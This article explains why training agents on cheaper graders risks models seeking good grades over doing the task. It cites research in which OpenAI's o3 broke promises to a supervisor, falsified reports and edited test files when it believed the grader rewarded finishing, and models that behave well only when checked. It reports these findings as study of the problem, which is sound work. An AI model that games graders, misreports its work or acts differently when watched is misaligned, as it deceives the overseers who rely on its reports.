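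Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with these sentences. When the assistant showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and relevant quotations, people used the correct information and were misled less often, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the same 280 sentences went to people, they must have judged about 85% of them correctly.

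This also saved labour. People checked about 25 sentences an hour, so checking every sentence once would take 76 hours, while checking only the 280 difficult ones would take about 11. However, as people became more skilled, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

Neither experiment tested an assistant that only points out flaws. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model built to do that. In that work, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

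AI assistance can be useful to reviewers even if it sometimes misleads them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether requests for a court ruling against an absent defendant met the legal requirements. They followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses. When such judgments are used to train an agent, though, the average benefit matters less than the kind of mistake that remains, because the agent can learn to repeat mistakes that its judges consistently miss.

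### Why a cheaper grader does not solve the problem

These methods make labels cheaper and sometimes better, but they all train the agent on a grader's verdicts, so it may learn to seek good verdicts instead of doing the task. This is hard to detect, because an agent whose goal is to help the user behaves the same as one whose goal is to please the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

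Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

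The table shows how often an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 each broke its promise. Both came from the same reinforcement learning run, which had included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It still kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

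To check whether later versions had just absorbed the documents better, the researchers also set other authorities against each other, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, although better absorption should have affected both kinds of conflict.

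The models that had learned to edit test files also became more sensitive to the grader's preferences. In one coding test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

The trend comes from only one training run of one model. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and in some the increase was small or uncertain. The evidence shows that reinforcement learning can make a model side more with its grader, but not that it always does.

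A cheaper grader allows much more training, but the agent still learns from the grader's judgments. Suppose a grader wrongly approves one attempt in 100,000. This would probably never happen in 5,500 labels, the number of comparisons used to train each of the 2017 Atari agents. In ten million attempts it would happen about 100 times, and each time training would make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

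A more accurate grader would make it harder for a model to get high grades without doing the task well. With a reliable proof checker and a correctly stated theorem, the only way to pass is to prove the theorem. But a model that learns to aim for high grades on such problems may do the same in open-ended work, where the grader is easier to fool. Developers could spend the money saved by automatic grading on having people check a small sample of the work more closely. Even those checks can miss the problem if the model recognises them and behaves well only because it is being checked.

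Training on more varied tasks may not be enough either, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score as well as one that shares its developers' aims. Changing a model's beliefs is one way to tell the two kinds of model apart, but Højmark and colleagues warn that this may stop working if future models notice that someone has changed their beliefs.
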